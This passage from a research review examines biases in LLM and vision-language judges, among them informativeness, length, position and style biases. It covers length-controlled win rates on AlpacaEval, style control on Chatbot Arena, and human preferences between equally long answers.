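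The judge would have to penalise repetition very heavily for this to explain the whole residual. If the padded answer is always the less informative one, a penalty that flips 5% of all verdicts in each subset against it makes the judge five points more accurate on informativeness-driven pairs and five points less accurate on correctness-driven pairs, so IB rises by ten points. To produce all of GPT-4o's remaining 44.6 points, the penalty would have to flip about 22% of verdicts in each subset, or more if some of the padded answers were the more informative ones.

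Tests on text do not show a penalty that large, although a preference for longer answers could be masking one. With Soumik's minimal prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 only slightly preferred the shorter answers, and GPT-4o had almost no preference.

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, which tested models that judge the quality of recorded speech. They took 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one from Wikipedia and one simplified, and generated speech for both in the same voice. They also made two longer versions of the simplified recording, one with added silence and one with repeated speech. The table shows how often five judges preferred the first recording in each comparison, with ties counted as half.

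| Comparison | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Simple sentence with silence, against simple sentence | 41% |
| Simple sentence repeated, against simple sentence | 46% |
| Fuller sentence, against simple sentence | 71% |
| Fuller sentence, against simple sentence with silence | 70% |

Both kinds of padding made the judges somewhat less likely to choose a sentence. If silence had had its full effect in the last comparison, the fuller sentence would have beaten the padded one about 78% of the time (from multiplying the odds in the first and third rows). It won 70% of the time, no more than it did against the unpadded sentence. Silence seems to have affected the judges' choices only when the sentences differed in little else.

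If vision-language judges behave the same way, a bias against padding explains little of the remaining IB. But silence is very different from wordy text, and averages can hide large differences between judges. In a separate test by Huo and colleagues, the judge UniSRM chose recordings with a second of silence at each end only 6.9% of the time, while other judges gave mixed results or many ties.

Zou and colleagues could test this without padding by calculating IB on the reasoning problems in *VL-RewardBench*, which already pair answers whose word counts differ by less than 10%. With about 318 pairs, the margin of error would be around ten points, which is enough to distinguish an IB of 40 from zero. The result would apply only to reasoning problems, where the longer and more detailed answers may fail for different reasons than descriptions of photographs do.

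### Is informativeness bias the root cause of length bias?

Informativeness bias (IB) remains high when lengths are equal, so length bias alone cannot explain it. This result does not support Zou and colleagues' caption, which calls informativeness bias "the root cause of length bias", because an equal-length test cannot measure the effect of length.

When richer answers are usually longer, a preference for either property raises both scores. A fall in one score therefore doesn't show by itself that one bias causes the other. Removing differences in length lowered informativeness bias (IB) by 17% to 39%, and the caption's reasoning could also be used to support the opposite claim, that length bias partly causes IB.

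Zou and colleagues also argue from the effects of BIRCH, their method of giving a judge a corrected combination of the two answers as a reference. BIRCH lowered both length bias (LB) and IB. If LB comes entirely from IB, the two should fall by roughly the same proportion, but in GPT-4o they did not. The table adds the results for four other judges on *MLLM-as-a-Judge*.

| Judge | IB | Fall in IB | LB | Fall in LB |
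|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 → 44.8 | 24% | 32.9 → 20.3 | 38% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 → 31.4 | 23% | 9.9 → 9.2 | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 52.9 → 35.9 | 32% | 26.7 → 20.4 | 24% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 47.1 → 36.7 | 22% | 25.8 → 20.7 | 20% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 29.5 → 27.5 | 7% | 19.3 → 14.6 | 24% |

LLaVA-OneVision fits the prediction well and Llama fits it fairly well. Gemini is not a clear exception, because its LB was so low that a proportional fall would have been only about two points, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.7 that Zou and colleagues measured.

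The results for Phi-4, like those for GPT-4o, are harder to explain by a single cause. Phi-4's length bias fell by nearly five points while its informativeness bias fell by only two, so something other than the drop in informativeness bias probably lowered its length bias.

For Phi-4, Zou and colleagues also cite the gap between IB and LB as support for their claim that "IB drives LB", but a gap between two scores does not show which one causes the other.

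### Summaries written to the same length

The best evidence from text comes from Zarei and colleagues, who held summaries of *Guardian* articles to a word limit. The table compares the judges' preferences before and after this limit.

| | First drafts | Within the word budget |
|---|---|---|
| Longer summary wins | 74% | 57% |
| Correlation between extra length and winning | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Average length of winner minus loser | 13–14 words | about 1 word |

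The longer summary's advantage over an even split fell by about 70%, from 24 points to 7. That is a much larger fall than in Zou and colleagues' results, but the two studies measured different things. Zarei and colleagues counted how often the longer text won, which should fall towards 50% as lengths become similar. IB is the rate at which judges wrongly pick the richer text, which can stay high even when lengths are similar.

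The remaining difference in length is also larger than the one-word average suggests. Pairs won by the shorter summary count as negative in that average, so they cancel out most of the pairs won by the longer one. If the gap was the same size whichever summary won, a 57% win rate for the longer summary and an average lead of one word imply a typical gap of about seven words. The same calculation gives about 28 words for the first drafts. Some of the remaining preference for longer summaries could therefore be a response to length.

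The correlation fell only to 0.16, which is also surprising. If each extra word had the same influence as before, cutting the typical length gap to a quarter should have cut the correlation to roughly 0.06. Perhaps words matter more under a tight length limit, because a summary with seven more words can fit in another fact. Or the summaries may have become more alike in other ways, so a small difference in length or content counted for more.

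Extending the shortest drafts probably narrowed the gap in information as well as the gap in length, because the longer versions had room for facts missing from the originals. Either change could explain the fall from 74% to 57%, so the result does not show that judges had been responding to length alone.

When Zarei and colleagues asked judges to compare the length-matched summaries on separate criteria, the judges were least consistent on informativeness. Even when the judges could declare a tie and wrote an analysis first, swapping the order of the summaries changed a median of 42.7% of their informativeness verdicts, compared with 15.3% for factual consistency, 10.3% for coherence and 4.0% for fluency. The summaries probably did differ in content, but the judges could not reliably identify which had more of the important facts.

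#### When position decides

The order of the summaries also affected overall preferences. When judges had to name a winner, swapping the order changed which summary won in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In these pairs, the judge chose the same position both times.

The favoured position depended on the layout of the prompt. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both times in 52% of pairs and the second both times in 1%. With the article last, it more often favoured the second summary. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

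Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they see little difference in quality. This is plausible, but they measured flips only in the length-controlled summaries, so they cannot show that equal lengths made position more important. The pairs that flipped were also barely more similar in content than the pairs that did not.

Position could affect the IB measured at equal lengths even if it is unrelated to informativeness. Suppose a judge has an IB of 60 when it judges by content, but picks by position in 30% of pairs. If the richer answer comes first half the time, the measured IB will be 0.7 × 60 = 42. Equalising lengths could therefore lower the measured IB just because the judge has fewer cues and picks by position more often. Zou and colleagues do not describe judging each pair in both orders, which would have shown how often this happened.

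### Do judges reward actual or apparent information?

A judge that prefers the richer of two equally long answers might be responding to the information the answer contains, or only to signs that it contains a lot. Zou and colleagues' measure does not distinguish these two cases because it counts false claims as information.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared specific answers with vague ones, which can seem informative because they touch on many topics but explain none of them. Their 100 questions were about research on language technology, where a useful answer needs detail.

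GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote the answer as a broad overview. It then rewrote the overview as a concrete answer of roughly the same length that went deeper into the most relevant point. The comparison was between these two rewrites, as in Reber and colleagues' method.

One question was how researchers have studied generating clarifying questions. The specific answer discussed the shift to models such as BERT and GPT and how researchers adapt them using ambiguous dialogues. The vague answer had eight headed points, including "Data Utilization" and "Prospective Trajectories", with little under each. Most of the human annotators preferred the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

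Four reward models picked the vague answer about 61% of the time on average. They disagreed with the majority of annotators on more than half of the questions, which is worse than chance. When used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also chose vague answers more often than people did.

This is evidence that some judges reward breadth that only looks informative. Both answers were meant to be about the same length, so a judge that rewarded actual detail should have preferred the specific one. After Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on examples in which the vague answer was the worse one, the models chose vague answers about 30 points less often.

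The evidence is not very strong, however. With 100 questions, 61% has a margin of error of about ten points, and averaging four reward models does not reduce it much because all four were trained on the same preference data. The annotators were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was testing. GPT-4o was only told to keep the lengths similar, and Bharadwaj and colleagues do not report how similar the lengths were.

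Formatting is another possible explanation. The vague answer in the example is a list with headings, and the same reward models preferred list-like answers to plain ones 89.5% of the time in a separate test. If broad overviews were often written as lists, the models may have preferred them for their format.

It is also debatable which answer counts as more informative under Zou and colleagues' labelling prompt. The prompt mentions depth and level of detail, which favour the specific answer, but also completeness, which may favour the overview. GPT-4o could reasonably choose either, so a preference for vague answers might raise or lower a judge's IB.

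The speech results also suggest that judges respond to apparent information. In one pair, the simple sentence was "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide", and the fuller one said that the name had "hence been used for a number of other settlement around the world". The fuller sentence takes about twice as many words to state the same fact. Judges preferred the fuller sentences 71% of the time, while people preferred them 54.7% of the time, which is not reliably different from an even split.

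Neither added silence nor repetition produced this preference, so the judges were not just rewarding longer recordings. They seem to have rewarded varied wording, which often comes with extra information but added little here. However, the judges were rating speech quality, and a longer, more natural sentence may have given the synthetic voice more chance to sound human.

### What is known about text-only judges?

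No study appears to have measured IB in judges that see only text. Zarei and colleagues had no human preferences to compare with, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did not separate cases where the more informative answer was right from those where it was wrong. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a "completeness bias" toward more comprehensive or detailed answers among the biases of Mistral-7B, a small model, but does not measure how often this bias overrides correctness.

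Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the nearest measurement in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They tested for "concreteness bias", a preference for answers with specific details such as numbers and technical terms. They took pairs of answers with human preferences and had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove such details from the better answer and add them to the worse one. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. They tested length in a similar way, and the table gives both results for seven of their 18 judges.

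| Judge | Correct verdicts lost, concreteness | Correct verdicts lost, length |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 1.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 66.0% |
| Prometheus-7B | 68.6% | 51.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 75.1% | 73.8% |

The stronger general-purpose models kept nearly all their correct verdicts when the worse answer gained concrete details. Prometheus and Auto-J, smaller models trained specifically for judging, lost most of theirs. Thirteen of the 18 judges lost more correct verdicts to length than to concreteness, whereas Zou and colleagues found informativeness bias larger than length bias in the vision-language judges they tested. However, the length and concreteness edits may have differed in strength, so this does not show that text judges are more sensitive to length.

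The low figures for strong judges may also understate their bias. After the rewriting, Zhou and colleagues kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the answer that people had preferred. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. But it also removed pairs in which the added details had misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those are the pairs most likely to mislead other strong judges.

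This test also doesn't hold length equal. When selecting the original pairs, Zhou and colleagues allowed the worse answer to be up to twice as long as the better one, and adding details to the worse answer could widen the gap further. Length may therefore explain some of the errors attributed to concreteness.

Text judges might still have a lower IB than vision-language judges, because they can often check a claim against what they know or work through the reasoning without having to interpret a picture. In the earlier model, IB is (1 − *q*)(2*r* − 1), where *q* is the share of pairs the judge verifies and *r* is how often it picks the richer answer in the remaining pairs. If *r* stayed at GPT-4o's 0.83, raising *q* from 0.12 to 0.6 would lower IB from about 58 to 26.

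Existing methods could measure informativeness bias in text judges. Researchers would need pairs of answers of nearly equal length, reliable human preferences and a label for the more informative answer in each pair. About 600 pairs in each subset would give a margin of error of around five points. Pairs that were already similar in length would be best, because padding would not affect the result.

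## Can length be removed by statistical adjustment instead?

A statistical adjustment estimates how much length influenced the verdicts, then calculates what the win rate would have been without that influence. It keeps all the answers unchanged, whereas every way of equalising length alters, replaces or discards answers.

### The length-controlled win rate

The best-known adjustment is the one that Dubois and colleagues added to AlpacaEval in 2024. They ask what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. To answer this, they fit a logistic regression, which converts a sum of terms into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the baseline never changes, the formula simplifies to

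probability that the judge prefers the model = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(Δ/σ) + ψ × γ)

where logistic(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). The three terms stand for the model, the length difference and the instruction:

- θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline.
- Δ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's response to them. The tanh function keeps the length term between −φ and φ, so each further word matters less.
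- γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly that difficulty affects this model's chances.

Dubois and colleagues estimate γ from all the models together and the other parameters for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change earlier scores. They then set the length term to zero and average over the 805 instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψ × γ)

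Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 1, the instruction term is 0.2, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or about 0.76, so the sum is 0.56 and the model has a 64% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2 and the chance falls to 45%.

The adjustment changed the leaderboard considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. An open model from Snorkel, whose answers were about 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

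### Gaming and agreement with people

The adjusted score is much harder to raise by asking for wordy answers. For GPT-4 Preview, adjustment shrank the gap in win rate between asking for brevity and asking for detail from 41 points to under ten (41.9% and 51.6%, respectively). Across the models that Dubois and colleagues tested, a normalised measure of this spread fell from 25% to 10%. Asking for detail still helped some models after adjustment, including Claude 2.1, which gained five points.

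The adjustment also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's worst answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes their losses to their length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. Adding a small penalty on large values of φ reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%.

They checked the adjusted ranking against human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, which corresponds to the typical disagreement falling from about 3.8 places to 2.2. The improvement could be luck, since their significance test gave a *p*-value of 0.07. The voters may also favour long answers, so a ranking that is closer to theirs could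 still have length bias.

In 2024 Dubois and colleagues knew of no automatic benchmark that correlated better with Chatbot Arena than length-controlled AlpacaEval, and researchers used it to compare training methods, as in *RainbowPO* (2024). The benchmark is probably of little use for ranking today's best models, though its method of adjusting for length has held up better. Current models should beat its baseline, GPT-4 Preview, so often that their scores would be hard to tell apart. The evidence that the benchmark agrees with people also comes entirely from models available by March 2024.

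### Style control

Chatbot Arena itself now uses a similar adjustment, which its founders, the research group LMSYS, introduced in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength β and assumes that

probability that A beats B = logistic(β_A − β_B)

Style control adds four terms to the sum, for differences in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The length difference is

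(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which LMSYS then rescales. Dividing by the total makes 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The regression estimates one coefficient per style feature for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model. The leaderboard then ranks models by the new values of β.

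The table shows the style coefficients when LMSYS adjusted for length, for formatting or for both.

| Adjusted for | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Length has by far the largest effect. The coefficient for lists falls by 72% once length is in the regression, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. Without a term for length, the coefficient for lists mostly reflected length. The coefficient for length may likewise reflect information, for which the regression has no term. LMSYS acknowledges the problem and gives the example of step-by-step working, which can make an answer both longer and better.

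Adjusting for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Style control is still in use. Arena, the company that now runs the site, says in its *FAQ* that it chose the Bradley–Terry model partly because it is easy to extend in this way. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for search in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it added terms for two other biases it found in votes from a new source. One favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation.

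### Two errors in one dataset

Adjusting for length can remove credit for real information and leave informativeness bias untouched. Suppose, for example, that the baseline always writes 200 words containing ten claims, and the judge responds only to the number of claims. Each extra claim adds 0.1 to the sum inside the logistic function (*a* = 0.1 in the earlier notation), and extra words add nothing (*b* = 0).

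Two models answer two questions each. The thorough model's answers are longer than the baseline's but have the same number of claims per word, and all its claims are true. The inventive model's answers are about as long as the baseline's, but it adds false claims, such as the invented name of the park.

| Model | Question | Extra words | Extra claims | Chance of beating the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
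| Thorough | 1 | +100 | +5, true | 62.2% |
| Thorough | 2 | +200 | +10, true | 73.1% |
| Inventive | 1 | −40 | +3, false | 57.4% |
| Inventive | 2 | +40 | +7, false | 66.8% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, the regression uses the number of extra words directly, without tanh, and has no instruction term. Both models add one claim for every 20 extra words. The regression therefore estimates that each extra word adds 0.1/20 = 0.005 to the sum, and the adjustment subtracts this amount for each one.

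| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 67.7% | 50.0% |
| Inventive | 62.1% | 62.2% |

The adjustment removes the thorough model's whole advantage, even though its extra claims were true and the judge never responded to length. The inventive model's extra claims were false, but it keeps its advantage because its answers were, on average, no longer than the baseline's. The adjustment therefore reverses the ranking and puts the worse model first.

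The error arises because the coefficient for length measures the total effect, *a*α + *b*, so subtracting it also removes the effect of the information that comes with length. Only the judge's response to information that length does not predict remains, whether that information is true or false.

We cannot detect the mistake from the thorough model's results, because a judge that responded only to length could have produced the same results. For that judge, cutting the win rate to 50% would have been correct.

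### Comparison with human win rates

Hu and colleagues argue that length strongly affects human preferences, so correcting for it afterwards is unreliable. They compared human preferences with the length-controlled win rate and with AdapAlpaca, which judges each answer against a reference of similar length. Five people judged each comparison. The table shows win rates in per cent for GPT-4's answers under three prompts.

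| Prompt | People, AlpacaEval | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, AdapAlpaca | Judge, AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.81 | 15.96 | 35.16 | 29.56 | 28.44 |
| Detailed | 61.61 | 65.83 | 54.13 | 56.02 | 55.36 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.70 | 70.16 | 49.37 | 58.88 | 57.81 |

For concise answers, the length-controlled win rate is more than 24 points above the human win rate. Averaged over the three prompts, the gap is 16.4 points, compared with 4.3 for the raw win rate. AdapAlpaca's win rate is always within 1.2 points of its own human baseline.

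Two of the differences Hu and colleagues report for AdapAlpaca do not match their table. For detailed answers, 55.36 − 56.02 is −0.66, not −0.78. For the Quality Enhancement prompt, 57.81 − 58.88 is −1.07, not +1.07. The average absolute difference is therefore 0.95 points rather than the 0.99 they report. These errors are too small to affect their argument.

### What would happen at equal length?

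Defenders of adjustment can fairly reply that Hu and colleagues test it against the wrong standard. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the judge would prefer if the answers were equally long. The people in the AlpacaEval column compared answers of different lengths, so there is no reason to expect the two numbers to match. AdapAlpaca has an easier test, because its judge and its human annotators saw the same pairs.

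The human results on AdapAlpaca are a fairer standard because the answers in those pairs are closer in length. The average gap between GPT-4's length-controlled rates and the human results falls from 16.4 points to 5.7 under this standard, and the gap for concise answers falls from 24 points to under 6.

This defence works less well for the other two models in Hu and colleagues' human evaluation. With the concise prompt, Llama 3 70B had a length-controlled win rate of 25.73%, but people chose its answers only 7.24% of the time on AdapAlpaca. For Qwen1.5 72B, the figures were 31.03% and 8.56%. AdapAlpaca may account for part of these gaps, because its shortest reference answers average 146 words and a concise answer could be much shorter.

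The reply also applies to the invented dataset. If the thorough model had to write 200 words, it would presumably make ten claims, as the baseline does, so 50% is the right win rate for a comparison at equal length. But a person choosing between the two models will receive the answers as the models write them, and the thorough model's are better. Dubois and colleagues list among their method's assumptions that one wants to compare answers as if they had equal length.

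They also want to score the model rather than the prompt, so GPT-4 with a concise prompt is still GPT-4 and should ideally score 50% against itself. By that standard, the 35.16% win rate that Hu and colleagues consider far too high is too low. More data would not settle this disagreement, which is mainly about what a win rate should measure.

Statistical adjustment also has a more practical problem. When a model's answers are nearly all longer or nearly all shorter than the baseline's, the regression has to predict verdicts at a length the model rarely produced. Hu and colleagues' five sets of GPT-4 answers, each written to a different length, suggest that the adjustment can then go badly wrong.

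| Average words | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.73 | 43.81 |
| 355 | 47.34 | 47.40 |
| 541 | 62.58 | 50.97 |
| 708 | 71.20 | 54.31 |
| 913 | 66.98 | 36.24 |

The adjustment makes the first four rates much more similar, as it should if they reflect the same model's ability. But it lowers the rate for the longest answers by more than 30 points, to below the rate for the shortest. The longest answers may well be worse at equal length, since GPT-4 probably had to pad them to reach 800 words.

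The formula may also be unreliable here. The longest answers average about 550 words more than the baseline's. If the standard deviation of that difference is 200 words, tanh(Δ/σ) is about 0.99 for a typical answer, close to its maximum of 1. The length term is then nearly constant, so the regression can barely separate it from the model's own strength, θ. The adjusted win rate would depend heavily on a few unusually short answers.

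### Comparing answers to the same question

A regression is more convincing when it compares answers to the same question, because differences between questions then cannot explain the result. The medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* makes this kind of comparison. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and the same models ranked the answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better (95% interval 1.20 to 1.43).

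The estimate still cannot separate length from content, because a model may write more on a given question when it has more to say, for example about side effects or when to refer a patient. Judges also had to score completeness, which gives longer answers a legitimate advantage. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* leaves open whether longer answers ranked higher because of added detail, unnecessary wordiness or both. Its comparison with doctors' judgements is unfinished, so it is not yet known whether doctors would also prefer the longer answers.

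This uncertainty would matter a lot if someone used the estimate to correct the ranking. The average ranks of the models in second to sixth place span only 1.25 places, from 3.37 to 4.62. If the second-placed model's answers were twice as long as the others', a correction of 1.31 places would drop it to sixth. That would be a serious mistake if the extra length were useful medical advice rather than padding.

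### The right length depends on the question

AlpacaEval's formula has a term for how hard each instruction is but none for how long its answer should be. φ has the same value whether the task is to decide if a tweet is offensive, which needs a few words, or to explain how to repot a plant, which needs several steps. Arena also found that style has different effects in search, which is further evidence that one correction does not suit every kind of question.

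Researchers who train reward models have made the same point. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that earlier corrections ignored people's legitimate preferences about length and so made reward models less accurate. Their method adjusts the influence of length for each query, and they report less unnecessary wordiness and better answers overall. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, train a reward model to distinguish people's preferences about content from their requirements for length. They also found that fine-tuned models often fail to follow explicit instructions about length, which their method aims to improve.

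Both methods could help the thorough model in the invented example, if its questions called for long answers. They would not necessarily remove the inventive model's advantage, because its answers are about as long as the baseline's and the judge prefers them for their false claims.

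## Do people also prefer informative answers at equal length?

A judge's preference is a bias only relative to some standard, usually what people choose. Zou and colleagues also assume that people have no informativeness bias. But if people choose the more informative of two equally long answers, a judge that does the same may simply be matching their preference.

### Descriptions of the same length with different content

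The most direct evidence comes from Kapur and colleagues, who made pairs of a kind rarely found among ordinary answers. They took 5,000 photographs from COCO, a public collection with five human-written captions for each picture. One caption served as the original description. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a verbose version, meant to give the same information in more words, and a composite version, which combined the details from all five captions. It also described each photograph directly, without the captions.

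One photograph shows three girls playing a video game, and the original caption includes only that. The composite caption adds that the girls are young, sitting next to each other and using Nintendo Wii wheels. The verbose caption describes them as "engaged in the activity of playing a video game together".

Kapur and colleagues measured specificity with CLIPScore, a rating of how well a text fits an image. The rating comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They scored each description against its own photograph and the 4,999 others, then ranked the photographs by score. A rank of 1 for the description's own photograph means no other photograph scored higher.

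| Description | Mean rank of its own photograph |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the photograph | 7.9 |
| Composite | 12.2 |
| Original | 26.8 |
| Verbose | 34.2 |

On average, about 11 other photographs fitted a composite description better than its own photograph did, compared with 33 for a verbose description. The four types ranked in the same order with much smaller sets of photographs, and composites were still more specific than verbose descriptions after adjusting for length. The verbose versions should have been as specific as the originals, since they were meant to have the same content. CLIP probably saw COCO captions in training, which would favour the original wording.

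Kapur and colleagues recruited 30 participants online and showed each of them 30 photographs, with two descriptions per photograph. Participants chose the description they would want if they could not see the picture. The composite and verbose descriptions in this study were matched in length, and people preferred the composites. The regression coefficient of 1.40 means the odds of choosing a composite were about four times the odds of choosing a verbose description. In a choice between the two, that corresponds to picking the composite roughly two times in three.

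People also preferred composites to the shorter originals. Word frequency and readability did not explain either result. In a second study with the same design, participants judged which description was more specific rather than which they preferred, and they again favoured the composites.

So *a* in the earlier formula is above zero for people as well as for judges. The result also fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that most annotators preferred specific answers to vague ones.

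### How strong is this evidence?

Thirty participants made 900 choices, divided among several pairings. The analysis did not account for differences between participants, so it may understate the uncertainty. The preference for composites over verbose descriptions would still exceed the margin of error if the true margin were twice the reported one, but the preference for composites over originals would not.

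The instructions are a bigger concern. Because raters often use length as a shortcut, Kapur and colleagues warned participants that some long descriptions contain less information than shorter ones, and told them to take this into account. The warning probably made people look harder at content, so the study may overstate how much people care about specificity when nobody prompts them.

The verbose descriptions also sometimes added information. One describes a man eating a hot dog and explains that a hot dog is a cooked sausage in a sliced bun. By Zou and colleagues' definition, this description is richer than the original, although it adds no detail about the photograph. People's preference for composites is therefore evidence that they want details about the picture, which is narrower than a preference for richness in general.

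The choice study did not use CLIPScore, so CLIPScore's limitations matter less here. CLIP handles spatial relationships poorly, so a rank may miss the difference between a slipper under a dog's chin and one on its head. Kapur and colleagues recommend the measure for comparing whole sets of descriptions rather than scoring single ones.

Finally, the composites were meant to be true. GPT-4o-mini built them from captions written by people and was told not to invent anything, but it could still make mistakes. For example, one composite describes a living room that contains a black and white picture of a room with three chairs. A caption had probably described the photograph itself as a black and white picture, and GPT-4o-mini treated it as an object on the wall. Such errors seem to be rare, so the study mostly shows what people prefer when the extra information is correct.

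### Asking for concision and imposing a limit

Kapur and colleagues also tried different ways of making GPT-4o-mini write less. When they asked it to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and their mean rank improved by about two places. When they limited it to 200 characters, the mean rank was about ten places worse than with the request for concision, even after adjusting for length.

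The researchers suggest that a model asked to be concise chooses which details to keep, while a hard limit may cut details arbitrarily. That is plausible, but the two instructions produced very different amounts of text. Both published examples of "concise" descriptions exceed 300 characters, and one has nearly 100 words. If few concise descriptions were under 200 characters, the adjustment for length relied on few descriptions of similar length from the two groups. CLIPScore also accepts at most 77 tokens, so the researchers had to exclude the longest descriptions.

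The result still matters for anyone equalising answers, because the wording of a length instruction may affect how much information survives.

### Earlier studies of summaries

Researchers were adjusting human preferences for length well before automated judges became common. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts in a way people would like. Paid labelers compared its summaries with those the posters had written. The model's summaries were longer, so the researchers used a regression to adjust for length, much as Dubois and colleagues later did for AlpacaEval. The adjustment lowered the model's win rate by about five points, to around 65%.

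People therefore had reasons besides length for preferring the model's summaries, and information was probably one of them. In separate ratings, the model's clearest advantage over a version trained without human feedback was in coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes). But the model's summaries also scored higher on accuracy and coherence, so the 65% does not measure a preference for information alone.

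In *From Sparse to Dense*, Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) varied information much more directly. For each of 100 news articles, GPT-4 wrote a vague summary and rewrote it four times. Each rewrite had to add one to three missing entities, such as people, places or organisations, without getting longer. Average length stayed between 67 and 72 tokens. The paper's first four authors read the five versions in random order and picked the best. GPT-4 separately rated each version out of five.

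| Version | Entities | Entities per token | People's first choice | GPT-4's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 0.089 | 8.3% | 4.41 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 0.129 | 30.8% | 4.58 |
| 3 | 9.9 | 0.148 | 23.0% | 4.57 |
| 4 | 10.8 | 0.158 | 22.5% | 4.61 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 0.167 | 15.5% | 4.58 |

People clearly disliked the vaguest version, but they also chose the densest one less often than the 20% expected by chance. For an article about a cyberattack on a television network, the denser summary added how many homes the network reaches, but squeezed the attack and the name of the network's director into an awkward phrase. The annotator preferred the summary with fewer facts.

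The exact peak in preference is uncertain. The annotators had designed the study, and their agreement on individual articles was only slightly above chance (kappa 0.112). One of them chose version 4 most often. The paper's text lists version 1 as the favourite of three annotators, but its table shows version 2.

GPT-4's rating peaked later, at version 4, but its ratings for the last four versions differ by only 0.04 points, which is too little to show that GPT-4 tolerates density better than people do. The human votes are more useful, because they show that a judge which always picked the most informative of several equally long summaries would often disagree with people, even if every fact were true.

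### Do judges favour length more than people do?

People tend to choose longer answers too, so a judge's raw preference for length overstates its bias. In an early example from Stiennon and colleagues' data, labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers compared the edited versions with the originals. People preferred the edit 88.6% of the time when it was longer and 76.2% when it was shorter. For the larger of two reward models, the figures were 89.2% and 66.0%.

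If the edits were improvements, people had a length bias (LB) of about 12 points and the reward model had one of about 23. Longer edits may have been bigger improvements, which would raise both scores, so the 11-point difference is a better estimate of the reward model's own bias.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for 12 judges. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a person compared the answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the same share for people, with ties counted as half. The table shows this score in percentage points for six judges, and how often each judge's verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

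| Judge | Preference for length relative to people | Verdict unchanged after swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +9.9 | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | 31.1% |

Ten of the 12 judges favoured longer answers more than people did. On average, judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%, so people shared most of the judges' apparent preference for length.

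A judge that picked at random would choose the longer answer half the time and score about −10, so Qwen2.5-7B's negative score does not show a preference for short answers. Qwen2.5-7B was closer to random than most judges, because in 46% of comparisons it chose whichever answer came first, even when the order was swapped. It also failed to give a valid verdict more than a quarter of the time.

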